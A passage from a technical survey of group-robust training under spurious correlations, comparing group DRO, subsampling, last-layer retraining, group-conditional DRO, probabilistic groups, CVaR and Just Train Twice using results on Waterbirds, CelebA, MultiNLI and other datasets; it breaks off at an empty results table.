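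They found the same pattern in photographs. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer network at different widths, using inverse-frequency weights. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to reach zero training error had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a simpler classifier on randomly generated combinations of image features. Its lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. With enough combinations to fit the training data, the lowest was 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

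### Removing common examples

If the number of examples to memorise determines which feature a network uses, removing majority examples should help. In the example with 3,000 data points, subsampling would leave 300 minority and 300 majority examples. A network using the spurious feature would still have to memorise 300 of them, but one using the core feature would have to memorise only about 95.

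Weights don't change these counts, because every example remains in the training set and the model still has to classify it correctly. Subsampling also removes some of the examples nearest to the boundary. Those examples determine where a maximum-margin boundary lies, so subsampling can change the final classifier even without regularisation.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subsample of CelebA, and its worst-group error was 15.1%. Among networks trained with weighted examples, the narrowest did best, with a worst-group error of 25.6%, while those large enough to fit the training data had worst-group errors above 60%. The average errors of the subsampled network (11.1%) and the narrow weighted network (11.3%) were almost the same, although the subsample contained only 3.4% of the training images.

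*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* tested how much each method depends on regularisation. The first column below gives the mean worst-group accuracy over four datasets with the best settings. The second gives the same mean when the researchers chose only among runs with the weakest weight penalty and no early stopping.

| Method | Best settings | Weak regularisation only |
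|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 |

With weak regularisation, group reweighting was only 2.3 points better than ERM, which is consistent with the maximum-margin argument. Group DRO lost 10.3 points and subsampling lost 1.5. Subsampling is therefore a safer choice for anyone who can't search through many settings. Its worst-group accuracy was also more stable during long training runs.

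The paper suggests that reweighting with early stopping works because it resembles subsampling. Sampling the groups equally draws the rare examples many times, so a short run covers all of them but only some of the common ones. The best reweighted runs lasted about three epochs on Waterbirds and two on MultiNLI, and the paper's formula implies that the network saw about 64% of the largest group. The explanation fits CelebA less well. The paper states that the best CelebA model saw 44% of the majority examples in three epochs, but the formula gives 44% after about one epoch. The paper's table of settings lists the best CelebA runs at about six epochs, by which time the network would have seen about 97% of the majority examples.

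Throwing away data hurts performance when the spurious cue is only mildly useful. The researchers conjecture that this is why subsampling does worse than group DRO on MultiNLI, where few hypotheses contain a negation word and a network must learn much more than that cue to do well.

### Whether larger models do harm

Other work finds no harm from larger models. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, study ordinary ERM in a regression problem with two groups. Inputs have the same distribution in both groups, but the outcome depends on them through different coefficients, $\beta_0$ in the minority and $\beta_1$ in the majority. The model is a regression on $N$ random non-linear features of the input, fitted to $n$ examples. They calculate its error on the minority as the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions grow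 in fixed proportions.

Once $N$ exceeds $n$, the model can fit every training example. As $N$ grows further, the minority error falls or stays level for every tested majority share and angle between $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. Pham and colleagues had found the same with neural networks in 2021.

These results conflict less than they might seem to with the 2020 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Maity and colleagues study ERM, and the 2020 experiments also showed ERM doing badly on the worst group at every model size. The harm from larger models appeared with weighted training, where the weights help a small model but can have little effect on a large one. The regression problem also has no spurious feature to avoid. Because both groups have the same inputs, no single prediction rule can be right for both.

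Maity and colleagues also report exceptions. In a plain linear regression with little noise, the minority error rises as the model grows. In classification, larger models help the minority if the angle between the two sets of coefficients is acute and harm it if the angle is obtuse. They warn against treating model size as a remedy and consider subsampling and group DRO far more effective.

Subsampling helps most in their analysis when the groups differ greatly. In the extreme case, $\beta_1 = -\beta_0$ and the majority makes up 80% of the data. A linear predictor fitted to unlimited data would use the average coefficient, $0.8\beta_1 + 0.2\beta_0 = 0.6\beta_1$. If the outcome has a variance of 1 apart from noise, the squared error, also excluding noise, is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ on the majority and $1.6^2 = 2.56$ on the minority. Subsampling to equal group sizes makes the coefficients cancel, so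 both groups have an error of 1. The minority's error falls because the model no longer applies the majority's pattern to it, but the model is now useless for predicting either group's outcomes. When the coefficients are similar, subsampling mostly wastes data, and very large models did slightly better with ERM.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds on land might never have learned to recognise the birds, or it might recognise them and still rely mainly on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues designed a method, deep feature reweighting, that helps to distinguish these possibilities. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works:

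1. Train a network with ordinary ERM on the original, unbalanced data.
2. Assemble a smaller set in which every group has the same number of examples, preferably from data that the network has not trained on.
3. Keep all the layers except the last one fixed, and retrain the last layer on the balanced set.

The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that combines them. Retraining the last layer can change how much each feature counts, but it can't create new features. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, retraining it on a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set was enough to match methods such as group DRO. If that result holds, the ERM network must already have had features that identify the rare group correctly. Its mistakes came mainly from giving too much weight to the spurious features.

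This makes the results on small groups less discouraging. The 56 images may be far too few to learn what a waterbird looks like, but the network can learn that from the 1,057 waterbirds on water and needs the rare group only to learn that the background is unreliable. The method should work less well when the rare group itself looks different from the common ones. For example, a rare disease may have signs that never appear in common cases, so the earlier layers may have no feature for them.

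The advice to use new data for the balanced set fits the memorisation account. A network that has memorised its rare training examples already classifies them correctly, so retraining the last layer on them changes it little. But holding data back causes problems when a group is tiny. The smallest group limits the size of every other group in the balanced set, and Delzer and Bender point out that the few examples left may no longer represent their groups.

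### Whether rare cases must be memorised

Strong regularisation limits memorisation, but Feldman (2020) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorisation is sometimes necessary. The argument concerns data with a long tail, where many rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share. Some of these kinds appear only once in the training data. A learning algorithm can't tell whether such an example is a mislabelled oddity or the only representative of a kind that will appear again. If it doesn't fit the example, it will probably get later cases of the same kind wrong.

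Failing to fit rare examples can reduce accuracy considerably. Suppose 1,000 rare kinds each make up 1 in 10,000 cases, and a training set has 10,000 examples. About 368 of the kinds will appear exactly once. If fitting one example is enough to recognise others like it, a model that does not fit these 368 examples misses about 3.7% of new cases that it could have got right.

In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, memorising an example corrects the prediction for that example alone, whereas Feldman assumes that it also helps with similar new cases. Both can happen in a real network. If the network fits a photograph of a gull against a bamboo forest using the gull's shape, other photographs of gulls may benefit, but if it uses an accidental arrangement of leaves, no other photograph will.

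The Waterbirds results with a strong weight penalty are consistent with Feldman's argument for ERM. Once ERM could no longer fit the rare training images, its worst-group test accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. But group DRO seems to have still fitted the rare images under the same penalty. Test accuracy on the smallest group was 84.6%, which was 15.4 points below training accuracy, implying that the network classified all 56 of the group's training images correctly. The penalty restricted the network as a whole, and group DRO shifted the resulting errors to other images.

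This protection covers only the groups that someone has labelled. A rare kind of bird within a group has no weight of its own, and a strong penalty could leave it with high error, just as ERM did with waterbirds on land. Feldman's objection is therefore most serious when the tail consists of many rare kinds that nobody has labelled.

### Choosing how much protection to give

Group DRO can put nearly all its weight on one group. When that group has only a handful of examples, the network may overfit them and learn little from everything else. One remedy is a penalty on weights that move too far from equality. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, for this purpose. In its standard form, the penalty changes the choice of weights to

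$$\max_q \; \sum_g q_g \hat{R}_g - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, u),$$

where $u$ gives every group the same weight and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution makes $q_g$ proportional to $e^{\hat{R}_g/\alpha}$. With two groups whose losses are 2.0 and 0.1, plain group DRO would give the first group all the weight, while an $\alpha$ of 1 would give it 87%.

Johnny and colleagues classified chest scans into four diagnoses and divided them into eight groups by diagnosis and gender. The smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had 5 of the 734 training scans. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

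| $\alpha$ | Mean F1 over both genders | F1 for women with squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain group DRO) | 0.804 | 0.526 |
| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.787 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.636 |
| 1.0 | 0.787 | 0.316 |

The best result came with an $\alpha$ of 0.5, but a small penalty did worse than none, and the scores go up and down without a clear pattern. With 155 validation scans spread over eight groups, a few cases could produce such swings. The paper's formulas also leave the penalty out of the update for the group weights. It appears only in the loss for the network's parameters, where its gradient is zero because it does not depend directly on them. Unless the code differs from the formulas, $\alpha$ had no effect on training, and the differences in the table are due to chance. Keeping the weights from collapsing is a reasonable aim, but this experiment is weak evidence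 that it helps.

Choosing the strength of such a penalty normally means training one network for every candidate value. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, learn the strength during training instead. They penalise the group weights' squared distance from equal weights, with strength $\eta$. For two groups with losses of 2.0 and 0.1, an $\eta$ of 4 would give the first group 74% of the weight. The method solves an inner and an outer problem together. In the inner problem, it trains the network's last layer on the training data with the penalised group weights. In the outer problem, it adjusts $\eta$ and the earlier layers to reduce the worst group's loss on validation data.

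The same method can also set the amount of protection against changes inside a group, such as the switch from gulls to puffins, which ordinary group DRO ignores. Jo and colleagues (2026) allow each group's distribution to shift by a limited amount. In practice, their method moves the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that increases its loss, up to a distance $\epsilon_g$, and trains on the result. They set $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, which gives smaller groups more protection and scales with group size in the same way as the adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Shen and colleagues learn a separate $\epsilon_g$ for each group from the validation loss, and report better worst-group predictions when the mix of groups and the examples within them change together.

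Learning from the validation loss can shift some of the overfitting to the validation set if the rare group has few examples there, especially since the method also uses those examples to train the earlier layers. Even ordinary tuning depends heavily on the validation set. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, choosing settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy reduced mean worst-group test accuracy by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling.

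Delzer and Bender designed their reproducibility study around this difficulty. They used small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations and kept the same correlations in the validation data, whereas earlier comparisons often had plenty of validation examples from rare groups. They found that tuning became unreliable. A validation set of 400 images with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set would contain only about five waterbirds on land, so each one would account for 20 percentage points of the group's accuracy.

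In their comparison, methods based on explainable AI, which examine what a network uses in an input, generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, from an earlier paper by Bender and colleagues. It alters each training image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the network was relying on something irrelevant, and the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. Many of these images belong to rare groups, so unlike reweighting, the method can supply examples for a group that has none.

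Delzer and Bender's ranking may not apply to normal uses of group DRO. They started every method from a network that had already learned the spurious correlation, whereas group DRO is usually applied from the start of training. The top-ranked method also relies on a teacher free of the bias, either a human expert or a model used in place of one.

Adding real examples of the rare group is another solution, and the groups may not need to be exactly balanced. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best linear classifier's mean accuracy over four groups for different mixes of those groups. Each example has one set of features that depends on the label and another that depends on a second attribute, with normally distributed noise in both. When the two sets were equally informative, balanced data gave a mean accuracy of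 0.921, and the best tenth of the 117,649 mixes tried all reached at least 0.918.

Pan and colleagues also calculate which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest from a given starting point, which is often not the most direct route to balance. That could save money when some groups are hard to find. But their theory assumes that the classifier is fitted to the exact distribution of the training data, as if there were unlimited examples in the chosen proportions. It therefore covers the misuse of a spurious feature but not overfitting. It would predict the same accuracy for two datasets with the same mix, even if one had 56 examples of the rare group and the other had 5,600.

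## How the choice of groups changes the result

Group DRO protects a rare kind of example only if it has its own group, because the method still averages the loss inside each group. In the example with models A and B, putting the common and rare cases in a single group would again lead to choosing A.

This limit has a simple form. Suppose a mode makes up a share $s_g$ of group $g$, and group DRO gives the groups weights $q_g$ that add up to one. The mode's share of the total weight is then

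$$\sum_g q_g s_g \;\le\; \max_g s_g,$$

so it can never exceed the mode's share of the group where it is most concentrated. A mode with a group of its own can receive all the weight, while a mode that makes up 5% of every group always receives 5%.

### Four faults in a set of groups

**Groups can be too coarse.** Suppose someone groups the Waterbirds images only by type of bird. The waterbird group then has 1,113 training images, of which 56 (5%) show a land background. With equal weights on the two groups, waterbirds on land have 2.5% of the total weight, compared with 1.2% under ERM. The background also still predicts the type of bird well, because it matches the bird in 95% of each group.

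**Groups can follow an irrelevant attribute.** *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Researchers tried balancing the training data by sex and altering the parts of the images that differ between the sexes, but neither removed the gap. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. Once the researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the model did equally well on both sexes, so sex was the wrong attribute for defining the groups.

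**Group labels can be wrong**, and even a low error rate can fill a small group with examples that belong elsewhere. If an annotator mislabels the background in 10% of the Waterbirds training images at random, about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep the correct label, but about 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water are recorded as being on land. Only 32% of the recorded group then belongs there. If a model got 10% of the recorded group wrong and all its mistakes fell on the true members, it would get 31% of them wrong.

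**Groups can be too small for their error to be estimated reliably.** Ten binary attributes give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so 10,000 examples would leave about ten per group even if they were spread evenly. In practice some groups would be empty. With ten examples, one mistake changes a group's accuracy by ten percentage points. Suppose a model's true error is 20% in every group. By chance alone, six or seven of the 1,024 groups should still show at least six mistakes in ten examples, and group DRO would concentrate on these groups although their true error is the same as the others'. A network can also easily memorise ten examples, which makes the overfitting of small groups worse.

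Finer groups dilute rare examples less but make each group's loss harder to estimate. Using every available attribute to define the groups is therefore not a safe way to avoid choosing among them.

### Groups that mix two kinds of example

A set of groups can also fail when rare examples share a group with examples that reinforce the spurious correlation. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) construct a case where no weighting of whole groups can break the correlation. The table below adapts their case to bird photographs, with 200 in each group.

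| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 50 | 100 |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 50 |
| Waterbird on water | 100 | 50 |

Across both groups, the background matches the bird in 300 of 400 photographs. To stop a model from treating water as a sign of a waterbird, training should give more weight to landbirds on water, which appear only in group 2. But group 2 also contains 100 landbirds on land and no waterbirds on land, so giving the whole group more weight makes land a stronger sign of a landbird. Giving more weight to group 1 instead makes water a stronger sign of a waterbird.

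| Weight on group 1 | Waterbirds among land backgrounds | Waterbirds among water backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

The proportion of waterbirds is always 50 percentage points higher on water than on land. If $q$ is the weight on group 1, the proportion is $0.5q$ on land and $0.5 + 0.5q$ on water, so the difference doesn't depend on $q$. The general limit gives the same answer, because mismatched photographs make up 25% of each group and therefore have 25% of the weight in any mixture.

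Zhou and colleagues' remedy, group-conditional DRO, also changes the weights of examples within each group. It sorts a group's examples by their current loss and gives a weight of $1/\beta$ to those with the highest losses. For a group of $n_i$ examples in a dataset of $N$, the fraction that gets this weight is

$$\frac{(N-n_i)\,\beta}{N-n_i\,\beta},$$

and the remaining examples each get a weight of $n_i/N$. Here $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The fraction is smaller for larger groups, because the method assumes that only a few examples in a large group need help. Updating these weights means sorting the whole training set, so the method does it only once per epoch, or when worst-group accuracy on validation data falls. The group weights change at every step.

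With $\beta = 0.5$, the method would select a third of each bird group, about 67 photographs, and give each a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0.5. If the 50 mismatched photographs in each group have the highest losses, their combined weight rises from 50 to 100 out of 200. If the losses also follow the same pattern in both groups, the background no longer predicts the bird.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with groups that they had deliberately mixed in two of them:

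- In CelebA, group 1 contained 65,487 non-blond men, 22,880 non-blond women and 22,880 blond women. Group 2 contained 1,387 non-blond men, all 1,387 blond men and 48,749 non-blond women.
- In MultiNLI, they split the negation words into two pairs. In one group, "nobody" and "nothing" appeared only in contradictions, and "no" and "never" only in the other two classes. Another group had the reverse pattern, and the last had no negation words.
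- FDCL18 contains about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The mixed groups were four varieties of English, as predicted by a classifier. This is a more natural fault, since the groups simply leave out the label.

The table gives worst-group test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. Each "clean" group is one combination of label and attribute, and the researchers always measured accuracy on clean groups. The group DRO columns use Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm.

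| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, mixed groups | Group-conditional DRO, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 | 82.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| FDCL18 | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 48.4 |

With mixed groups, group DRO performs almost the same as ERM. Weighting within groups recovers most of the lost accuracy, but its average accuracy was lower than ERM's by 6.6 points on CelebA, 1.4 on MultiNLI and 7.7 on FDCL18. The researchers chose among their models by worst-group accuracy on clean validation groups, so somebody still had to know the right groups and label some data with them.

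The CelebA result has a slightly different cause from the bird example. A suitable weighting does exist, since a weight of about 0.69 on group 2 would make blond hair equally common among men and women, at about 8%. But group DRO sets its weights according to losses. A model that calls every face non-blond is right on about 97% of group 2 and 79% of group 1, so group 1 probably has the higher loss and gains weight. All the blond men are in group 2, but they make up only 2.7% of it, too few to raise its average loss much.

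### Comparing many definitions on the same data

Alloula and colleagues varied the group definition while keeping the data and training settings the same. They modelled their datasets on the chest X-ray case. Each dataset has a label, a spurious attribute that usually matches the label, and a second attribute that affects only how often the two match.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Second attribute | Size |
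|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA faces | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, the spurious attribute matches the label in 87.5% of examples. The rate is 95% for one value of the second attribute and 80% for the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of the label and the two attributes are equally common. ERM's accuracy fell from 89–95% on validation data with the same mix as the training data to 66–87% on the test data.

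The design makes the second attribute look like the problem. A model that relied entirely on the spurious attribute would have an accuracy of 95% on one half of the training mix and 80% on the other. In all four datasets, ERM's validation accuracy differed more across the second attribute than across the spurious one. For the X-rays, the gap was 11.6 points between the sexes and 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker, so someone who looked only at these gaps would group the patients by sex.

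Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with ERM and four other methods, using three random seeds for each setting. Two of the four, group DRO and resampling, reweight the data. Resampling does this by drawing from every group equally often. The other two change the model. Domain-independent learning gives each group its own output layer on top of shared features, and conditional fair representation learning (CFair) trains the model's features to be similar across groups for examples with the same label.

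The experiments covered 15 sets of groups for the reweighting methods and 12 for the others. The table below gives the main results for reweighting, averaged over both methods (group DRO and resampling) and the four datasets. The accuracies are for the groups defined by the two values of the second attribute, which someone worried about the observed gap would want to help. The shares column is calculated from the proportions in the training data and gives the maximum weight that mismatched examples can receive.

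| Groups used in training | Largest share of mismatched examples in any group | Lower of the two accuracies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 70.5% | 6.4 |
| Random | about 12.5% | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Label | 12.5% | 69.6% | 7.7 |
| Spurious attribute | 12.5% | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| Second attribute | 20% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and label | 20% | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Matched or mismatched | 100% | 77.2% | 4.0 |
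| Spurious attribute and label | 100% | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| All three | 100% | 79.2% | 2.0 |

The results depended on whether some group isolated the mismatched examples. Grouping by the spurious attribute and label helped each half of the data more than grouping by the halves themselves. Grouping by the spurious attribute alone did not help the reweighting methods, because 87.5% of the examples in each of its two groups still had the same label. It did help domain-independent learning, which raised the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) on the X-rays by 0.07. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

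In this table, every set of groups that failed to isolate the mismatched examples did worse than no mitigation, but only by 0.6 to 1.2 points. The standard deviations over seeds are about two points, so none of these differences is convincing alone. Grouping by the second attribute was no worse than grouping at random, which suggests that much of the harm comes from using these methods without useful groups, whatever the attribute. The evidence of harm is stronger across individual experiments, where grouping by the second attribute lowered AUC in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and method, by as much as 0.14 for CFair on MNIST.

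On average, the wrong groups lowered the reweighting methods' performance by about one point, while the right ones raised it by seven to nine. Alloula and colleagues recommend avoiding mitigation when nobody knows whether the available attributes are related to the errors.

To explain the results, they calculated how closely a reweighted training set could match the test data. The KL divergence between the two was 0.527 before reweighting, and none of the unsuccessful groupings reduced it. Grouping by the spurious attribute and label reduced it to 0.113, and grouping by all three variables reduced it to zero. These figures measure the divergence of the test distribution from the weighted training distribution, which is the reverse of the formula printed in the paper. Lower divergence went with higher AUC, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. But the divergences fall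 into three clusters, so the correlation mainly reflects the split between useful and useless groupings.

The remaining 0.113 also comes from averaging inside groups. Within the mismatched groups, 80% of examples have the same value of the second attribute, so after balancing by spurious attribute and label, the spurious attribute still matches the label in 73% of one half of the data and 36% of the other. Using the second attribute as well to define the groups corrects this.

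Finer groups did no harm in these experiments. Results changed little when each group was randomly split in two, or when the CivilComments groups used more specific mentions of gender or religion. But random splits don't isolate any new mode, and even the smallest half-groups would have contained about 3% of the data, or around 100 examples in a dataset the size of the X-ray set. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about groups of ten examples.

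The same pattern appeared on MNIST when the spurious attribute matched the label in 77.5% of examples instead of 87.5%. However, the experiments only cover spurious correlations that disappear in the test data. The researchers also chose the training settings for ERM and used a weak weight penalty of 0.0001 throughout. These choices may understate what group DRO can achieve with good groups.

### When approximate groups are good enough

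Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO still worked well with quite inaccurate groups. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, they repeated the CelebA experiment but replaced the gender label with whether the person was wearing lipstick. They also added four attributes that were not the source of the spurious correlation: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these gave $2^6 = 64$ groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. The approximate groups kept about 84% of group DRO's improvement over ERM.

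Several differences help to reconcile this result with the failures above. Each of the 64 groups contained only one hair colour, whereas both of Zhou and colleagues' mixed CelebA groups contained blond and non-blond faces. Lipstick is also closely related to gender, so most blond men presumably fall into the groups of blond people without lipstick. If a third of the blond women wore no lipstick, for example, blond men would make up about 15% of the blond faces without it, compared with 0.9% of the whole training set. The women in those groups may help too, because the network can learn from them that a face without lipstick can have blond hair. The second attribute in Alloula and colleagues' datasets was a much poorer substitute, because it could raise the share of mismatched examples only from 12.5% to 20%.

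The experiment had plenty of data, averaging about 2,500 images per group, and used a strong weight penalty. Four irrelevant attributes did limited damage under these conditions. With 4,795 images, as in Waterbirds, 64 groups would average 75 images each, and many would have far fewer.

A proxy can be useful even if it only imperfectly separates the examples where the spurious cue fails. It is less clear how much of the 7.8-point loss came from the proxy and how much from the extra groups, because Sagawa and colleagues changed both at once.

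### Errors in the group labels

Group labels may be wrong because people misreport their details, records are out of date, or a classifier supplied the labels. When Alloula and colleagues corrupted the group labels for groups defined by spurious attribute and class label, performance declined once the error rate exceeded 10%, but group DRO and resampling still beat ERM. With half the group labels corrupted, the lower of the two accuracies was 74.1%, compared with 77.9% for correct labels and 70.5% for ERM.

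The way they added the errors helps explain this. They drew each wrong label in proportion to the groups' shares of the training data, so few examples from large groups moved into small ones. With half the labels redrawn, about 53% of the examples labelled as belonging to a rare group, one with only 6% of the data, would still belong there. In the Waterbirds example above, a 10% error rate reduces that figure to 32%, because a tenth of one large group is mislabelled as belonging to a tiny one. An overall error rate is therefore of little use without knowing which groups are mislabelled as which.

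Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, give a bound that makes this more precise. Let $p_j$ be the distribution of examples in the true group $j$, and $\hat{p}_j$ their distribution in the recorded group. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. If the true and recorded groups make up the same share of the data, then

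$$\mathrm{TV}(p_j, \hat{p}_j) \;\le\; P(\hat{G} \ne j \mid G = j),$$

where $G$ is an example's true group and $\hat{G}$ its recorded one. The right-hand side is the proportion of true members with the wrong label.

For example, suppose a group has 1,000 true members, and the records leave out 100 of them but include 100 outsiders. The true and recorded groups share 900 members, so their distributions differ by at most 0.1. An error rate is an average of zeros and ones, so a model's error rates on the two groups also differ by at most 0.1. If a model gets 5% of the recorded group wrong, it gets at most 15% of the true group wrong.

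The condition on group size is essential. In the Waterbirds example, only 10% of waterbirds on land have the wrong label, but the recorded group is nearly three times as large as the true one, so the distance between the distributions is about 0.68, far above 0.1. The bound on errors also applies only to quantities with a limited range, such as an error rate. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few missing examples could greatly change the loss that group DRO minimises.

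Wang and colleagues use the bound for fairness constraints, such as a requirement that a model identify at least a certain proportion of the positive cases in every group. They propose two ways to satisfy a constraint on the true groups:

- One method requires the constraint to hold for every distribution within the calculated distance of the recorded group.
- The other uses a small additional dataset with both true and recorded groups to estimate how often each recorded group corresponds to each true one. The constraint must then hold for every way of assigning examples to true groups that fits these frequencies.

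"Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups" tested two robust methods for satisfying fairness constraints when some group labels are wrong. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 from census data, and whether someone would default from credit card data, with between 10% and 50% of the group labels corrupted. Trusting the recorded groups led to larger violations for the true groups as the error rate rose. Both robust methods satisfied the constraints on average at every error rate, but made more prediction errors overall. The method that guards against all distributions within a set distance of each recorded group generally made more errors than the other, because some of those distributions could not result from the actual labelling errors. The experiments did not test group DRO, although the same idea could extend its worst case to all distributions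 near each recorded group.

A different approach is to keep the uncertainty about each example's group. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace the single group label with probabilities. Their method, PG-DRO, minimises

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{ig}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{ig},$$

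where $Q_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. A photograph of a landbird on a lakeshore might count as 0.6 of an example in "landbird on water" and 0.4 in "landbird on land". The term with $C$ is the adjustment for group size from earlier, with the sum of probabilities in place of a count. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method is ordinary group DRO with that adjustment.

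Ghosal and Li obtain the probabilities from a separate network, which they train to predict the attribute using a small set of examples with group labels. On CelebA, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% with 988 labelled examples, while group DRO reached 88.7% with labels for all 182,637 training and validation examples. The difference in accuracy is well within the variation between runs, but their method needed far fewer labels.

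The more informative comparison gives both methods the same predictions, one as probabilities and the other rounded to the most likely group. Over ten combinations of dataset, labelling method and amount of labelled data, using probabilities raised worst-group accuracy by 0 to 3.0 points, or 1.6 on average. With all the validation labels, for example, the standard labelling method gave 91.0% on Waterbirds with probabilities and 88.0% with rounded labels. Most of PG-DRO's improvement over ERM therefore comes from predicting the groups, and keeping the probabilities adds a little more.

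Probabilities can help only when the network is unsure about the images it gets wrong. If it assigns a waterbird on land to the water group with 99% confidence, the image has almost the same effect as one with a wrong group label. The user must also choose the attribute, and accurate probabilities for an irrelevant attribute would still produce irrelevant groups.

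## Reweighting hard examples when the groups are unknown

If nobody knows which attribute should define the groups, training can use the losses instead. If a model has learned some kind of example poorly, its losses on those examples should be high, so giving more weight to high-loss examples might help.

### The worst fraction of examples

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. For $n$ training examples with losses $\ell_i$, an equivalent definition is

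$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1.$$

If $\alpha$ is 5%, no example can have more than 20 times its ordinary weight of $1/n$. The sum is largest when the worst 5% of examples each have this maximum weight and the rest have none. If $\alpha$ is 100%, every example has a weight of $1/n$, and CVaR is the ordinary average.

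CVaR limits the loss of groups that nobody has identified. A group with a share $p$ of the data has $pn$ members, so its average loss gives each member a weight of $1/(pn)$ and every other example a weight of zero. If $p$ is at least $\alpha$, these weights satisfy the constraint, so CVaR, which is the maximum over all such weights, is at least the group's average loss. A CVaR of 0.4 at the 5% level therefore means that every subset with at least 5% of the data has an average loss of at most 0.4. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the same bound for expected losses. The bound on a model's training CVaR covers only its training loss, as with group DRO.

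In the example with models A and B, the rare 5% of cases are also the worst 5% under either model, so the CVaR at 5% is 2.0 for A and 0.4 for B. Minimising CVaR therefore selects B, as group DRO does, but doesn't need group labels. A larger $\alpha$ adds common cases to the worst fraction, but B still has the lower CVaR for any $\alpha$ below 85%. At 85%, the rare cases make up 5.9% of the worst fraction, which is the threshold from the original example.

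The example favours CVaR because all common cases have the same low loss. Suppose instead that another 5% of the data were difficult common cases, with a loss of 3.0 under both models. The CVaR at 5% would then be 3.0 for both models, and the rare cases would not affect the choice between them. The bound would still hold but would be too loose to be useful.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a simpler way of using the losses, called JTT:

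1. Train a network with ERM, but stop early so that it can't fit all the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies (the "error set").
3. Make a new training set that contains each of these examples several times and all others once.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM.

Early stopping matters because a network that fits every training example makes no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, JTT worked best when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs.

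The table gives worst-group test accuracies in per cent. CVaR DRO minimises CVaR directly. Learning from Failure, an earlier method, trains two networks together. The first is designed to favour easy examples, and the second is trained with more weight on the examples where the first does badly.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
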